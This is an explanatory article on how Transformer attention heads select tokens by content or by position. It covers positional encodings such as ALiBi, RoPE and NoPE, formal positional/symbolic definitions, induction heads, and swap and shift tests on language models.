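# Content-based and position-based attention in trained Transformers: how to tell them apart, and why a model may read by position

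## How an attention head selects a token, and where position enters

A Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Predicting the next token usually requires information from an earlier token, called the target token. The model's attention heads fetch this information. A head can find the target token by the information it contains (content-based attention) or by its place in the sequence (position-based attention).

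Suppose a developer trains a model only on short records whose fifth token is a city, each followed by a request for the city. The model can succeed either by recognising the city among the other entries or by copying the fifth token. Both rules pick the same token on every training input, so the training score cannot distinguish them. If someone moves the city to third place, the content rule still finds it, while the position rule returns whatever token is now fifth.

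In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a network with an external memory two ways to address it. Content-based addressing compares a vector with what each memory slot holds, while location-based addressing can move the focus by a given number of slots. They noted that content-based addressing can in principle do both jobs, since a slot's content may include its own address, but in their experiments some forms of generalisation depended on having location-based addressing built in.

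### One head, step by step

The model first looks up a vector for each token, the token embedding, and every layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel through which early layers pass results to later ones. Halfway up a deep model, the vector at a token therefore holds both the token's identity and whatever earlier layers have written there, which can include information about other tokens or about position.

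Write $x_i$ for the vector at token $i$. A head multiplies it by three matrices of trained weights to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head then takes the dot product of the query at token $i$ with the key at each token $j$ up to and including $i$. This number is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. For one head in a language model, the computation that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced comes to this:

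$$a_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad w_{i,j} = \frac{e^{a_{i,j}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{a_{i,\ell}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} w_{i,j}\, v_j$$

The score $a_{i,j}$ is the attention logit. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, keeps the logits from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one. The weights from each token to each earlier token make up the head's attention map. A fourth trained matrix, $W_O$, converts the weighted sum of values into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

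The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the mask sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, and softmax gives them a weight of zero.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the input is "box", "7", "=", and the head retrieves the digit for the last token. Keys have four entries, so the divisor in the formula is √4 = 2. The query at "=" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

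| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Logit | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (10, 0) |
| 7 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.84 | (0, 10) |
| = | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (0.4, 8.4), mostly the value of "7" with a small contribution from "box". The head passes this through $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at "=". The model makes its prediction by scoring the residual stream vector at "=" against every entry in its vocabulary. This head has performed the readout, the attention step that brings the target's information to the position where the model makes its prediction.

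Keys that reflect only the tokens and keys that reflect only slot numbers can produce the same three logits, and therefore identical attention maps, on the original input. Swapping "box" and "7" distinguishes the two heads. If the keys reflect only the tokens, the logit of 3 moves with "7" to the first slot, and the head still copies the digit. If they reflect only slot numbers, that logit stays at slot two, and the head copies "box".

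In both versions, the queries and keys determine where the head attends, while the values and $W_O$ determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues describe these as completely separable. To show this, they imagine running a model once, recording every attention map, and then running it again with those maps held fixed. In a model built only from attention layers, with some minor simplifications, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because only the copying remains to be computed.

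A head that always attends to slot five still produces a different city for each record, because the value comes from whatever occupies the slot. Correct and varied answers are therefore not evidence that the head found the city by its content.

### How position gets into the logit

The dot product itself does not depend on token order. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, describe self-attention as an operation on sets, so designers usually supply position separately. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, write the logit in general form as $L(x_i, i, x_j, j)$, a function of two vectors and two indices, and use it to formally define the two kinds of attention. Designs differ in how $i$ and $j$ enter this function.

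The simplest method is to add a position vector to each token embedding before the first layer. The residual stream then carries position along with content, and position can reach queries, keys and values. A learned absolute encoding, which GPT-3 used, has one trained vector for each absolute index, the token's place counted from the start of the input. A token past the last trained index has no vector. Vaswani and colleagues tried both learned vectors and fixed vectors made of sine and cosine waves, and got nearly identical results. They preferred the waves partly because a shift by a fixed number of tokens is then a linear operation on the position vector, which should make it easy to attend by relative offset, the distance from the query token back to another token. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend by relative offset in small models that add position vectors to the queries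 and keys. One of these heads attended to either the present token or the previous one.

Another approach leaves the embeddings alone and adds a number to the logit. In ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, subtract a penalty that grows in proportion to distance:

$$a_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j)$$

The slope $m$ is a constant that differs between heads. In a layer of eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, halving each time, so some heads strongly favour recent tokens and others hardly do. With the steepest slope, the logits of "box", "7" and "=" in the example above become −1, 2.5 and 1, and the digit receives a weight of 0.80. If the first two tokens are swapped, the digit is one step further away, and its logit falls to 2 and its weight to 0.69. The head still attends mostly to the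 digit, but how much of it the head copies now depends on the digit's position.

Raffel and colleagues' T5 model also adds a number to the logit, but the number is learned during training. Each head has 32 of these numbers, one for each range of offsets. The ranges widen with distance up to an offset of 128, beyond which all offsets share a single value. A single layer therefore cannot distinguish between distances past 128 tokens, though later layers can recover some of these differences by combining information that earlier layers gathered from nearby tokens.

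Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced rotary position encoding (RoPE) in *RoFormer*. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls RoPE the most common strategy for standard multi-head attention, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, describe it as a core component of Transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

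RoPE multiplies where the older methods add. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's index. Take a single pair that turns by $\theta$ radians per token. Let the query's arrow have length $|q|$ and direction $\alpha$, and the key's arrow length $|k|$ and direction $\beta$. With the query at index $i$ and the key at index $j$, the arrows end up pointing in directions $\alpha + i\theta$ and $\beta + j\theta$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals

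$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\alpha - \beta + (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

The two indices enter the logit only through their difference, the relative offset. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* gives the intuition that moving the query and the key by the same amount turns both arrows equally, so the angle between them stays the same. If both arrows start in the same direction with length 1, and $\theta$ is 1, then a query at index 10 and a key at index 8 give cos 2, or about −0.42, as do a query at index 1,010 and a key at index 1,008. The full logit is the sum of such terms over all the coordinate pairs.

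In the standard setting, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian. Over ten tokens, the fastest pair makes more than one and a half full turns, while the slowest barely moves. At short distances, the slow pairs therefore contribute almost a plain dot product of content, while the contribution of the fast pairs changes sharply with each token of distance. A RoPE head can be mainly content-based or mainly position-based, depending on whether training has made the components of its queries and keys large in the slow pairs or in the fast ones.

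*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows how a fast pair can produce a head that always attends to the previous token. If every token has the same key, and the query is that key turned back by one step, the fastest pair gives a logit at offset $r$ proportional to cos($r$ − 1). The logit peaks at $r$ = 1 and drops to 0.54 of the peak at offsets 0 and 2. It climbs back to 0.96 of the peak at offset 7, when the arrow has almost completed a circle, but longer vectors widen the gap. With a peak logit of 100, the previous token gets about 50 times the attention weight of the token at offset 7. Barbero and colleagues found a head with this previous-token pattern in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, and a head in the last layer in which each token attends to itself.

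Barbero and colleagues also dispute a common account of why RoPE works, which is that it makes the dependence between tokens decay with distance. Su and colleagues had listed this decay as one of RoPE's advantages. Barbero and colleagues reproduced something like it when every query and key was the same constant vector, but not when they drew queries and keys at random. They also proved that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at exactly that distance. RoPE by itself therefore imposes no general preference for nearby tokens, unlike ALiBi.

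ALiBi, the T5 bias and RoPE all modify the attention logits but not the values. Press and colleagues suspected that leaving the values unmodified helps on inputs longer than those seen in training.

### Position from the causal mask alone

Some Transformers, known as NoPE models, have no position encoding. Their logit is the plain dot product, and as Urrutia and colleagues point out, the key's index does not enter it. Yet NoPE language models still learn positional information. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without encodings. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 13.10 without an encoding and 13.05 with a learned absolute encoding.

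They then trained small classifiers to guess each token's absolute index from its vector at each layer. In the NoPE model, the guesses were no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle layer they were about as good as in the model with learned encodings. The NoPE model also depended on token order, since shuffling the tokens before a prediction raised the loss from about 4 to about 11.

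A model without positional encoding probably gets position information from the causal mask, which lets the second token attend to two tokens and the tenth to ten. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens gives a special start token a weight of 1/2 at the second token and 1/10 at the tenth, and a later step can convert that weight into a count. Haviv and colleagues tested this idea on models without the mask, in which every token can attend to the whole input. Removing the positional encoding from these models raised perplexity from about 4 to 147. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found position information even in an untrained causal Transformer with random, frozen weights and random inputs, and found more of it in deeper layers.

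It is less clear how far this can replace an explicit encoding. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved that the first layer of a NoPE model can write absolute indices into the residual stream, and that later layers can then compute logits as a content term plus a term that depends only on relative offset. The attention maps of their trained NoPE models most resembled those of models with T5's bias. Barbero and colleagues object that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which they consider a practical limitation. They also prove that NoPE cannot produce the previous-token construction described above, because identical keys give equal dot products and therefore uniform attention. A NoPE head can attend by position only if earlier layers have made the vectors differ between positions,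 in which case the keys themselves contain positional information.

### Induction heads

Heads in different layers can also combine the two kinds of selection. An induction head continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is A, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. This relies on a head in an earlier layer, which copies the identity of the preceding token into each token's vector. The vector at the earlier B therefore records that A came before it, and the query at the current A matches that record. The earlier head selects by position, while the induction head selects by content, namely the copied identity of A rather than B itself. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies such heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics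 don't help. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested their importance by setting the output of every induction head to zero. On a task of predicting synthetic sequences, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model kept only a little of its accuracy. Removing the same number of other heads at random did little or no damage.

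## What counts as content-based and as position-based attention

Swapping "box" and "7" distinguished two heads with identical attention maps. Urrutia and colleagues used this kind of swap to formally define "positional" and "symbolic" attention, where "symbolic" means content-based.

### The two definitions

Take one input and one query token, at index $i$. Leave the query where it is, and shuffle the vectors of the earlier tokens among their slots. Write $\pi$ for the shuffle and, since the query is fixed, $s(x, j)$ for the logit that a vector $x$ gets in slot $j$. The head acts positionally on this input if, for every shuffle and every earlier slot $j$,

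$$s(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = s(x_j, j)$$

Slot $j$ then has the same logit whichever vector sits in it. The head acts symbolically if, for every shuffle and every earlier slot $j$,

$$s(x_j, \pi(j)) = s(x_j, j)$$

Each vector then keeps its logit whichever slot it moves to.

Suppose tokens A, B and C come before the query, in that order, and three heads all give them the logits 0, 4 and 1. The positional head assigns these logits to slots 1, 2 and 3, while the content head assigns them to the tokens A, B and C. The mixed head adds a content term of 0 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C to a position term of 1 for whichever token is in slot 2. The table shows what happens when B and C trade places. The weights leave out the query's own token.

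| Head | Logits in the order A, B, C | Logits in the order A, C, B | Weight on B before the swap | Weight on B after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Content | 0, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Mixed | 0, 4, 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The mixed head meets neither definition. The logit of slot 2 falls from 4 to 2 when C replaces B, so the head isn't positional. The logit of B falls from 4 to 3 when B moves to slot 3, so it isn't symbolic. Adding T5's bias or ALiBi's penalty to a content-based dot product gives this kind of mixed head.

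RoPE can mix content and position in a way that cannot be written as such a sum. In a single pair of coordinates, the direction of a token's key determines the distance at which its logit peaks, so one token may score highest two places before the query and another five places before it.

Both definitions apply to a head on a particular input, so the same head can meet a definition on one input but not on another. They also concern the vectors that reach the head's layer, each of which may hold much more than the identity of the token at its position. This matters for heads above the first layer.

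### Why a focused head cannot meet both definitions

Only a head that gives every earlier token the same logit can be exactly positional and exactly symbolic on the same input. Urrutia and colleagues call this the positional-symbolic exclusion principle, and they prove a version that also covers heads that come close to meeting both definitions. For a query at index $n$, let $\lambda$ be the list of logits of the $n-1$ earlier tokens. Then

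$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda) \le \frac{\lVert\delta^{\text{pos}}\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta^{\text{sym}}\rVert^2}{(n-1)!\,(n-1)}$$

The list $\delta^{\text{pos}}$ contains, for every shuffle and every slot, the change in the slot's logit when the shuffle puts another vector there. The list $\delta^{\text{sym}}$ contains the change in each vector's logit when the shuffle moves that vector. Each list has $(n-1)!\,(n-1)$ entries, so the right-hand side is the mean squared entry of $\delta^{\text{pos}}$ plus the mean squared entry of $\delta^{\text{sym}}$. If both means are small, the logits can vary only slightly, and softmax weights the earlier tokens almost equally.

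In the three-token example, the logits 0, 4 and 1 have a variance of 2.89. The bound works out as follows:

| Head | Mean squared change in a slot's logit | Mean squared change in a vector's logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0 | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Content | 5.78 | 0 | 5.78 |
| Mixed | 3.11 | 0.44 | 3.56 |

The mixed head is much closer to symbolic than to positional, which fits with B keeping most of its weight after the swap.

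The proof compares the logits of two tokens, say B in slot 2 and C in slot 3, in two steps. The first step replaces B's vector in slot 2 with C's. A positional head's logit stays the same because the slot hasn't changed. The second step moves C's vector from slot 2 to slot 3. A symbolic head's logit stays the same because the vector hasn't changed. If a head is both positional and symbolic, neither step changes the logit, so the two tokens' logits are equal. If a head is only approximately positional and symbolic, the inequality $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$ bounds the square of the total change by twice the sum of the squared changes in the two steps. The theorem follows because the variance of the logits is half the mean squared difference between two randomly chosen logits.

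The theorem leaves out the query token's logit for itself, so "uniform" means uniform over the earlier tokens. For example, a head with a logit of 10 for the query token and 0 for every earlier token meets both definitions, although in a short input nearly all its attention goes to the query token.

### Tasks that require one kind of head or both

Urrutia and colleagues then designed tasks to show what each kind of head cannot do. Their proofs apply to a one-layer, one-head model whose token vectors contain no information about position.

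In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number $j$, and the correct output is the symbol at index $j$. Counting from zero, the correct output for the list "d, a, c, b" followed by 2 is "c". No symbolic head can solve this task. When the list is shuffled, a symbolic head's weights move with the symbols, so the weighted sum of values stays the same. The model must then give the same answer for "d, a, c, b" and "d, c, a, b", although the correct answers are "c" and "a". This argument works for any method of putting position into the logit.

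A positional head with a single RoPE angle can solve the task for lists of a given length. Every symbol gets the same key, and the number $j$ determines how far the query is rotated in advance. The logit at slot $i$ is then $\cos(\theta(j-i))$, which is largest at $i = j$. The content of the query selects the slot, so a positional head need not always attend to the same place. The definition only requires that the contents of the earlier slots not affect its attention.

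The retrieval task reverses these requirements. The input is a list of letter-number pairs followed by a letter, such as "a3, b7, c1" then "b", and the correct output is the only pair with that letter, "b7". A head without positional encoding can solve this by giving each letter its own direction, so that the query for "b" matches the key of "b7" wherever that pair is in the list.

A positional head cannot solve the retrieval task if the model outputs the token with the largest attention weight. Suppose the head gives slot 2 the most weight and the model correctly outputs "b7". After "b7" and "c1" trade places, slot 2 still has the most weight, so the model outputs "c1" even though the correct answer is still "b7".

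This result requires what Urrutia and colleagues call a simple head, one with no further computation after the attention step. They give a counterexample with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small feed-forward network that follows attention in a standard Transformer layer. The input has three tokens: two pairs and a query letter. The head assigns them logits of 1, −1 and 0 based on position alone, which gives weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Its output is a weighted mixture of all three tokens that still encodes which pairs were present and which letter was the query. The MLP uses this information to pick the pair whose letter matches the query. Urrutia and colleagues call the construction "rather artificial", but it shows that a model can select by content after a purely positional head.

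The partial induction task requires both content and position. The queried letter now occurs at least twice in the list, and the correct output is the last pair that contains it. For "b7, a3, b2, c1" followed by "b", the answer is "b2". A symbolic head fails because its output stays the same when "b7" and "b2" are swapped, although the correct answer changes. A simple positional head also fails, because swapping "b2" and "c1" leaves the correct answer unchanged but puts a different pair in the slot the head attends to.

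One head with two RoPE angles can solve it. One angle is zero, so its coordinates compare letters without regard to distance. The other is small, and its coordinates add a slight preference for recent tokens:

$$\text{logit} = (\text{letter match}) + \cos(\theta_2 \times \text{distance})$$

Suppose the letter match is 1 for "b" with "b" and 0 for "b" with "a" or "c". With $\theta_2$ = 0.1, the logits for "b7, a3, b2, c1" are 1.92, 0.96, 1.98 and 1.00, so the head attends most to the later "b". With $\theta_2$ = 1.5, they are 1.96, −0.21, 0.01 and 0.07, so the head attends most to the earlier "b", which is the wrong one. This happens because the arrow has turned almost a full circle at a distance of four.

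Urrutia and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training models with one layer, one head and one angle on inputs of 32 tokens plus a query. Models with very small angles did badly on the index task, and those with large angles did badly on retrieval. No model with a single angle solved partial induction, but a model with one angle at zero and another that was not too large did.

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, used a version of the index task in which the model must count back the number of tokens given by the final number. For "a z b y c x d w 5", the answer is "y". They trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on chains of up to four such steps, and on matching chains in which each step follows a letter instead of a number. The number chains required both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter chains required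 only symbolic ones. Once a model has found an answer, its later layers only have to preserve it. Either kind of head can do this in principle, but the trained models used symbolic ones.

### Kinds of position

The 2025 index task requires an absolute index and the 2026 version requires a relative offset, but both definitions treat these two kinds of position alike. The query stays in place during the shuffle, so each earlier slot keeps both its index and its distance from the query. Distinguishing absolute from relative position requires changing the input length.

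*InfoFlow* (2026) describes a small model that attends by absolute index. The model was trained on sequences of ten random tokens, in which a special summary token collects information from the rest. After training, the summary token gave a weight of 1/3 to each of positions 1, 2 and 3 and no weight to the others, whatever the tokens were.

The first-layer heads in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), by contrast, select tokens by relative offset. The paper constructs these heads by hand, zeroing the matrix that compares token contents and putting all of each head's attention on one distance. One head copies the token one place back, another the token two places back, and so on.

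Attention weights can depend on absolute position even when the logits depend only on relative offset. If a head gives the previous token a logit of 2 and every other token, including the current one, a logit of 0, the previous token gets a weight of 0.79 when the query is the third token of the input, but only 0.07 when it is the hundredth, because softmax then divides the attention among many more tokens.

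Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, identified this as one of two ways absolute position affects attention in models with RoPE. The other is through the residual stream, where vectors that differ between positions change the queries and keys. When they predicted attention scores from relative offset, adding absolute position explained up to another 5% of the variance in a single head of a Llama model, 11% in a Qwen model and 24% in a Mistral model. Most of the effect came from queries among the first few tokens of the input.

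Position can also mean an item's rank in a list, called its group index, and language models sometimes retrieve information by group index. Suppose the text is "Ann likes red" followed by "Bob really likes blue", with one token per word, and a rule returns the colour in the first clause. It returns "red", at index 3. If the clauses trade places, it returns "blue", at index 4. After the same swap, a content rule that looks for "red" would still return "red", now at the end, and a rule that reads index 3 would return "likes". Neither formal definition covers group index directly, because both number individual tokens rather than clauses.

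A position can also be a distance from a marker, as in "the token right after the word *City*". This rule combines both kinds of selection, since the model must find the marker by its content and then count from there. The following table shows how the four rules differ, assuming that they all initially pick the same target token and that the added text contains no second marker.

| Rule | Two filler words added at the front | Two filler words added just before the query | A whole clause added at the front |
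|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute index | Picks another token | Same token | Picks another token |
| Relative offset | Same token | Picks another token | Same token |
| Group index | Same token | Same token | Picks another token |
| Distance from a marker | Same token | Same token | Same token |

Attention to a token that always comes first is easy to confuse with attention to the first position. In many language models, heads direct much of their attention to the beginning of the input, a pattern known as an attention sink. In Llama and Mistral models, the input automatically begins with a special token that marks the start. When Ruscio and colleagues moved this token to position 8, counting from zero, the sink moved with it. In the strongest head, the average attention on position 8 was 0.92 in the Llama model and 0.94 in the Mistral model. Replacing the token with an uncommon word suppressed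 the sink.

These results suggest that the sink depends more on the token than on its position. The evidence is less clear for Llama, where one head still gave position 0 an average weight of 0.59 after the marker had moved. Qwen has no automatic start token, and its sink formed on whatever token came first.

### Applying the definitions to harder cases

The definitions have to specify an input because a head can attend by content on one input and by position on another. If the input repeats one word many times, the first layer of a RoPE model computes the same unrotated key for every token. Only distance can then affect the logits of a given query, so every head in that layer attends by position on that input, including heads that attend by content on ordinary text. In a NoPE model, a head with identical keys gives them all the same logit for a given query, so it meets both definitions.

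A previous-token head is positional if it works like the hand-built heads in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. Shuffling the earlier vectors changes what such a head copies but not its attention logits, and the definitions concern only the logits.

An induction head is harder to classify. On the input "A B C D A", the head attends from the last A to the B in slot 2, because the vector there records that the preceding token was A. If a researcher swaps the vectors in slots 2 and 4 just before they reach the head, the high logit moves to slot 4 with the vector that holds this record, so the head is symbolic by the definition.

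Suppose the researcher instead swaps the words in the input, giving "A D C B A". The previous-token head in the earlier layer runs again and records that D, now in slot 2, comes after A. The induction head still attends to slot 2 rather than following B to slot 4, so it looks positional in this test. If the words "A B" move together, the attention follows them. The result of a swap test on the input therefore depends on which words move together. When Urrutia and colleagues turned their definitions into scores for trained language models, they swapped whole name-and-colour statements.

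The second layer of the circuit in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* is not purely symbolic either. It compares the last few tokens before the query with the tokens recorded at each earlier position, and its attention grows exponentially with the strength of the match. It also has a position term that suppresses nearly all of the earliest positions, which have too few tokens before them for a full comparison. Moving a matching vector into one of those positions would lower its logit, so strictly speaking, the head meets neither definition, although content determines nearly everything it does.

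### Position stored as content

The definitions differ from the everyday idea of position when a head matches a position tag, which is information about a token's index that an earlier layer has written into the token's vector. Kazemnejad and colleagues show in their proof how a NoPE model could do this. The first layer's MLP converts each token's attention weight on the start token into the token's index $t$. In the next layer, part of the query at position $t$ is $(1, -t)$, and part of the key at position $i$ is $(i, 1)$. Their dot product is $i - t$, so the logit falls by 1 with each step back from the query.

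The same approach can pick out a single slot. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that the MLP can write any function of the position, so suppose it writes both $i$ and $i^2$. A query of $(4, -1)$ then gives slot $i$ a logit of $4i - i^2$. In a record with a name, a city and a job in slots 1, 2 and 3, the logits are 3, 4 and 3. The head attends most to slot 2, and scaling up the query would increase that slot's share of the attention.

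The formal test classifies this head as symbolic, even though the model retrieves whatever is in second place. Suppose a researcher swaps the vectors in slots 2 and 3 at the head's own layer. The tag moves with the rest of the vector, and the head's logits depend entirely on what the keys contain, so the logit of 4 moves to slot 3 and the head still picks the city. If the researcher instead rewrites the record as name, job, city and runs the whole model again, the earlier layer tags the job as number 2, and the head picks the job.

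The same applies to every NoPE model, because the key's index affects a NoPE head's logit only through the vectors. Each of these heads is therefore symbolic on every input. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, nevertheless trained six-layer NoPE models on tasks that require position, such as reversing a string of up to 16 digits and reporting where a digit first appears in a number. For the digit 4 in 134504392, the correct answer is 2, counting from zero. The models generally exceeded 90% accuracy on test examples.

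This doesn't contradict the proof that no symbolic head can solve the index task, because that proof covers only one-layer models. In one layer without positional encoding, the last token receives a weighted sum of the earlier tokens, which is the same whatever their order. With two or more layers, the causal mask makes order matter, because reordering the input changes the vectors passed to the next layer.

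Learned absolute encodings raise a similar problem in the very first layer. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at index $j$ and $p_j$ for the vector that represents the index. Kazemnejad and colleagues expand the dot product of the query and the key into four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K$$

A head could find the previous token using only the last term. Whether it counts as symbolic or positional depends on whether the analyst treats the position vector as part of the token's vector or as part of its index. If $x_j$ in the definition stands for the sum $e_j + p_j$, a shuffle moves the position vectors along with the tokens, and the head counts as symbolic. If $x_j$ stands for $e_j$ alone, the position vectors stay in their slots, and the same head counts as positional. The token's vector and its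 index are harder to separate in later layers, because the earlier layers have mixed token and position information.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, with a positional head in a model that selects by content. In another kind of induction circuit, an early head finds the previous A by its content and copies that token's position to the current A. A later head then uses that position to attend to the next token. If the model uses RoPE, the later head can be positional, much like the head that solves the index task. The model still selects by content, because if "A B" moves elsewhere in the text, the early head finds A's new position and the later head attends to the token after it.

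A claim about a head therefore needs different evidence from a claim about the model. Swapping vectors at the head's own layer, with everything else fixed, shows what its logits depend on. Swapping tokens in the input and letting every layer recompute shows which rule the whole model follows. For example, if the model trained on records whose fifth token is always a city has no positional encoding, all its heads are symbolic, but it may still return whatever token comes fifth.

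## Tests that move the target and look only at the output

The simplest way to find out which rule a model follows is to move the target and see whether the answer changes. These tests need only the model's output, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose weights are private.

Take the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie. What does Joe love?" If we count words and ignore punctuation, the target "jam" is the sixth word. It is also seven words before the final "love", and it belongs to the second clause. Four rules therefore give the right answer:

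- **Absolute index:** return the sixth word.
- **Relative offset:** return the word seven places before the last one.
- **Group index:** return the food in the second clause.
- **Content match:** find the clause that contains "Joe" and return its food.

The table shows what each rule returns after each of four changes to the prompt. The filler before the list is "By all accounts", the new clause is "Tim loves tea", and the filler before the question is "Now tell me". In the last column, Joe's and Pete's clauses trade places.

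| Rule | Original | Filler before the list | New clause before the list | Filler before the question | Two clauses swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute index | jam | ale | ale | jam | pie |
| Relative offset | jam | jam | jam | pie | pie |
| Group index | jam | jam | ale | jam | pie |
| Content match | jam | jam | jam | jam | jam |

After the swap, all three position rules return "pie", so the test can distinguish content from position but not one position rule from another. The position rules still agree because the swap doesn't change the prompt's length or number of clauses. Adding the filler and the new clause separates them, so that each rule gives a different set of answers across the tests.

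Swapping Ann's and Pete's clauses would not distinguish the four rules, because Joe's clause would stay in the middle and all four would still return "jam". The filler has three words, the same as each clause, so that a rule that misses the target returns another food. With one filler word, the absolute-index rule would return "loves", which a language model is unlikely to give as an answer whatever its heads attend to. Joe's clause is also second from the end, so a rule that counts clauses backwards would fail only in the last column. Adding a clause after Pete's would reveal such a rule, because Pete's clause would then be second from the end.

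It also helps to record which wrong answer the model gives. An answer of "ale" after a new clause is added at the front fits two of the rules, while "pie" fits none and may just mean that the longer prompt made the model less accurate.

### A rule that outputs cannot expose

The three position rules in the table ignore the question. If the question changes to "What does Pete love?", they still return "jam", so a model that answers both questions correctly must be using the name in the question. But it could still be reading by position. It might use "Joe" to work out that Joe's clause is number two, then return the food in clause two. After the swap, it would work out that Joe's clause is number three and return the food from there, so it would answer "jam" in every column.

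This two-step rule and the content rule give the same answer to every prompt in which each name appears once. We can't tell them apart by adding filler or reordering the prompt, because they differ only in what the model passes from one step to the next.

Language models seem to work this way some of the time. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) describe the two-step rule as the prevailing account of how models answer such questions. They looked for it in nine models by replacing internal activations, and found that the models used a group index alongside other, more content-based signals. The test in the table would have classed all of these signals as content matching.

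A wrong answer can therefore count against the content rule, but a full row of right answers doesn't establish it.

### Shifting the position numbers

Adding filler to move the target also gives the model extra tokens to attend to, and it may change how the model interprets the rest of the prompt. A shift test avoids this by changing only the position numbers. In a model with learned absolute encodings, the experimenter can give the first token the vector for index 101, the second the vector for index 102, and so on. Every relative offset stays the same, so a model that relied only on content and relative offsets would produce the same output.

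*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) ran this test on GPT-2 and OPT, which predict the next token, and on RoBERTa and BART, which learned by filling in missing text. The first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether the grammatical one had the lower perplexity. Shifting the positions sharply reduced the scores of every model except RoBERTa, and the next-token models did worst. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift.

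They also tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six standard language tasks. Most scores fell after a shift, particularly when the prompt contained no worked examples, and larger models were no more robust. The effect was erratic, though, and for many prompts accuracy was highest at a nonzero shift.

In a third experiment, Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models at one shift and tested them at the same shift or a different one. Scores fell when the shifts differed. But scores were also lower when both stages used the same non-zero shift than when neither used a shift, so overfitting to the fine-tuning positions can't fully explain the drop.

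These results show that absolute index affects the computation somewhere, but not that a head finds its target by absolute index. In training, a token at index 101 always had 100 tokens before it, and the causal mask lets a model estimate that number independently of the position vectors. After a shift, the two sources of position information disagree. Sinha and colleagues think this mismatch probably explains why the next-token models did worst. Still, *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that moderate shifts didn't change GPT-2's top prediction for three short, simple prompts, including "The capital of France is".

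Most language models have since moved to RoPE, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran shift tests on 33 public models with three kinds of position encoding. Each model answered 3,000 questions on tasks that included copying words, closing brackets, adding small numbers and looking up keys. The table shows the results of shifting every position index by 256.

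| Encoding | Number of models | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | 12 | Fell by 0.13 to 0.52 |
| RoPE or ALiBi | 21 | At most 0.0003 in either direction |

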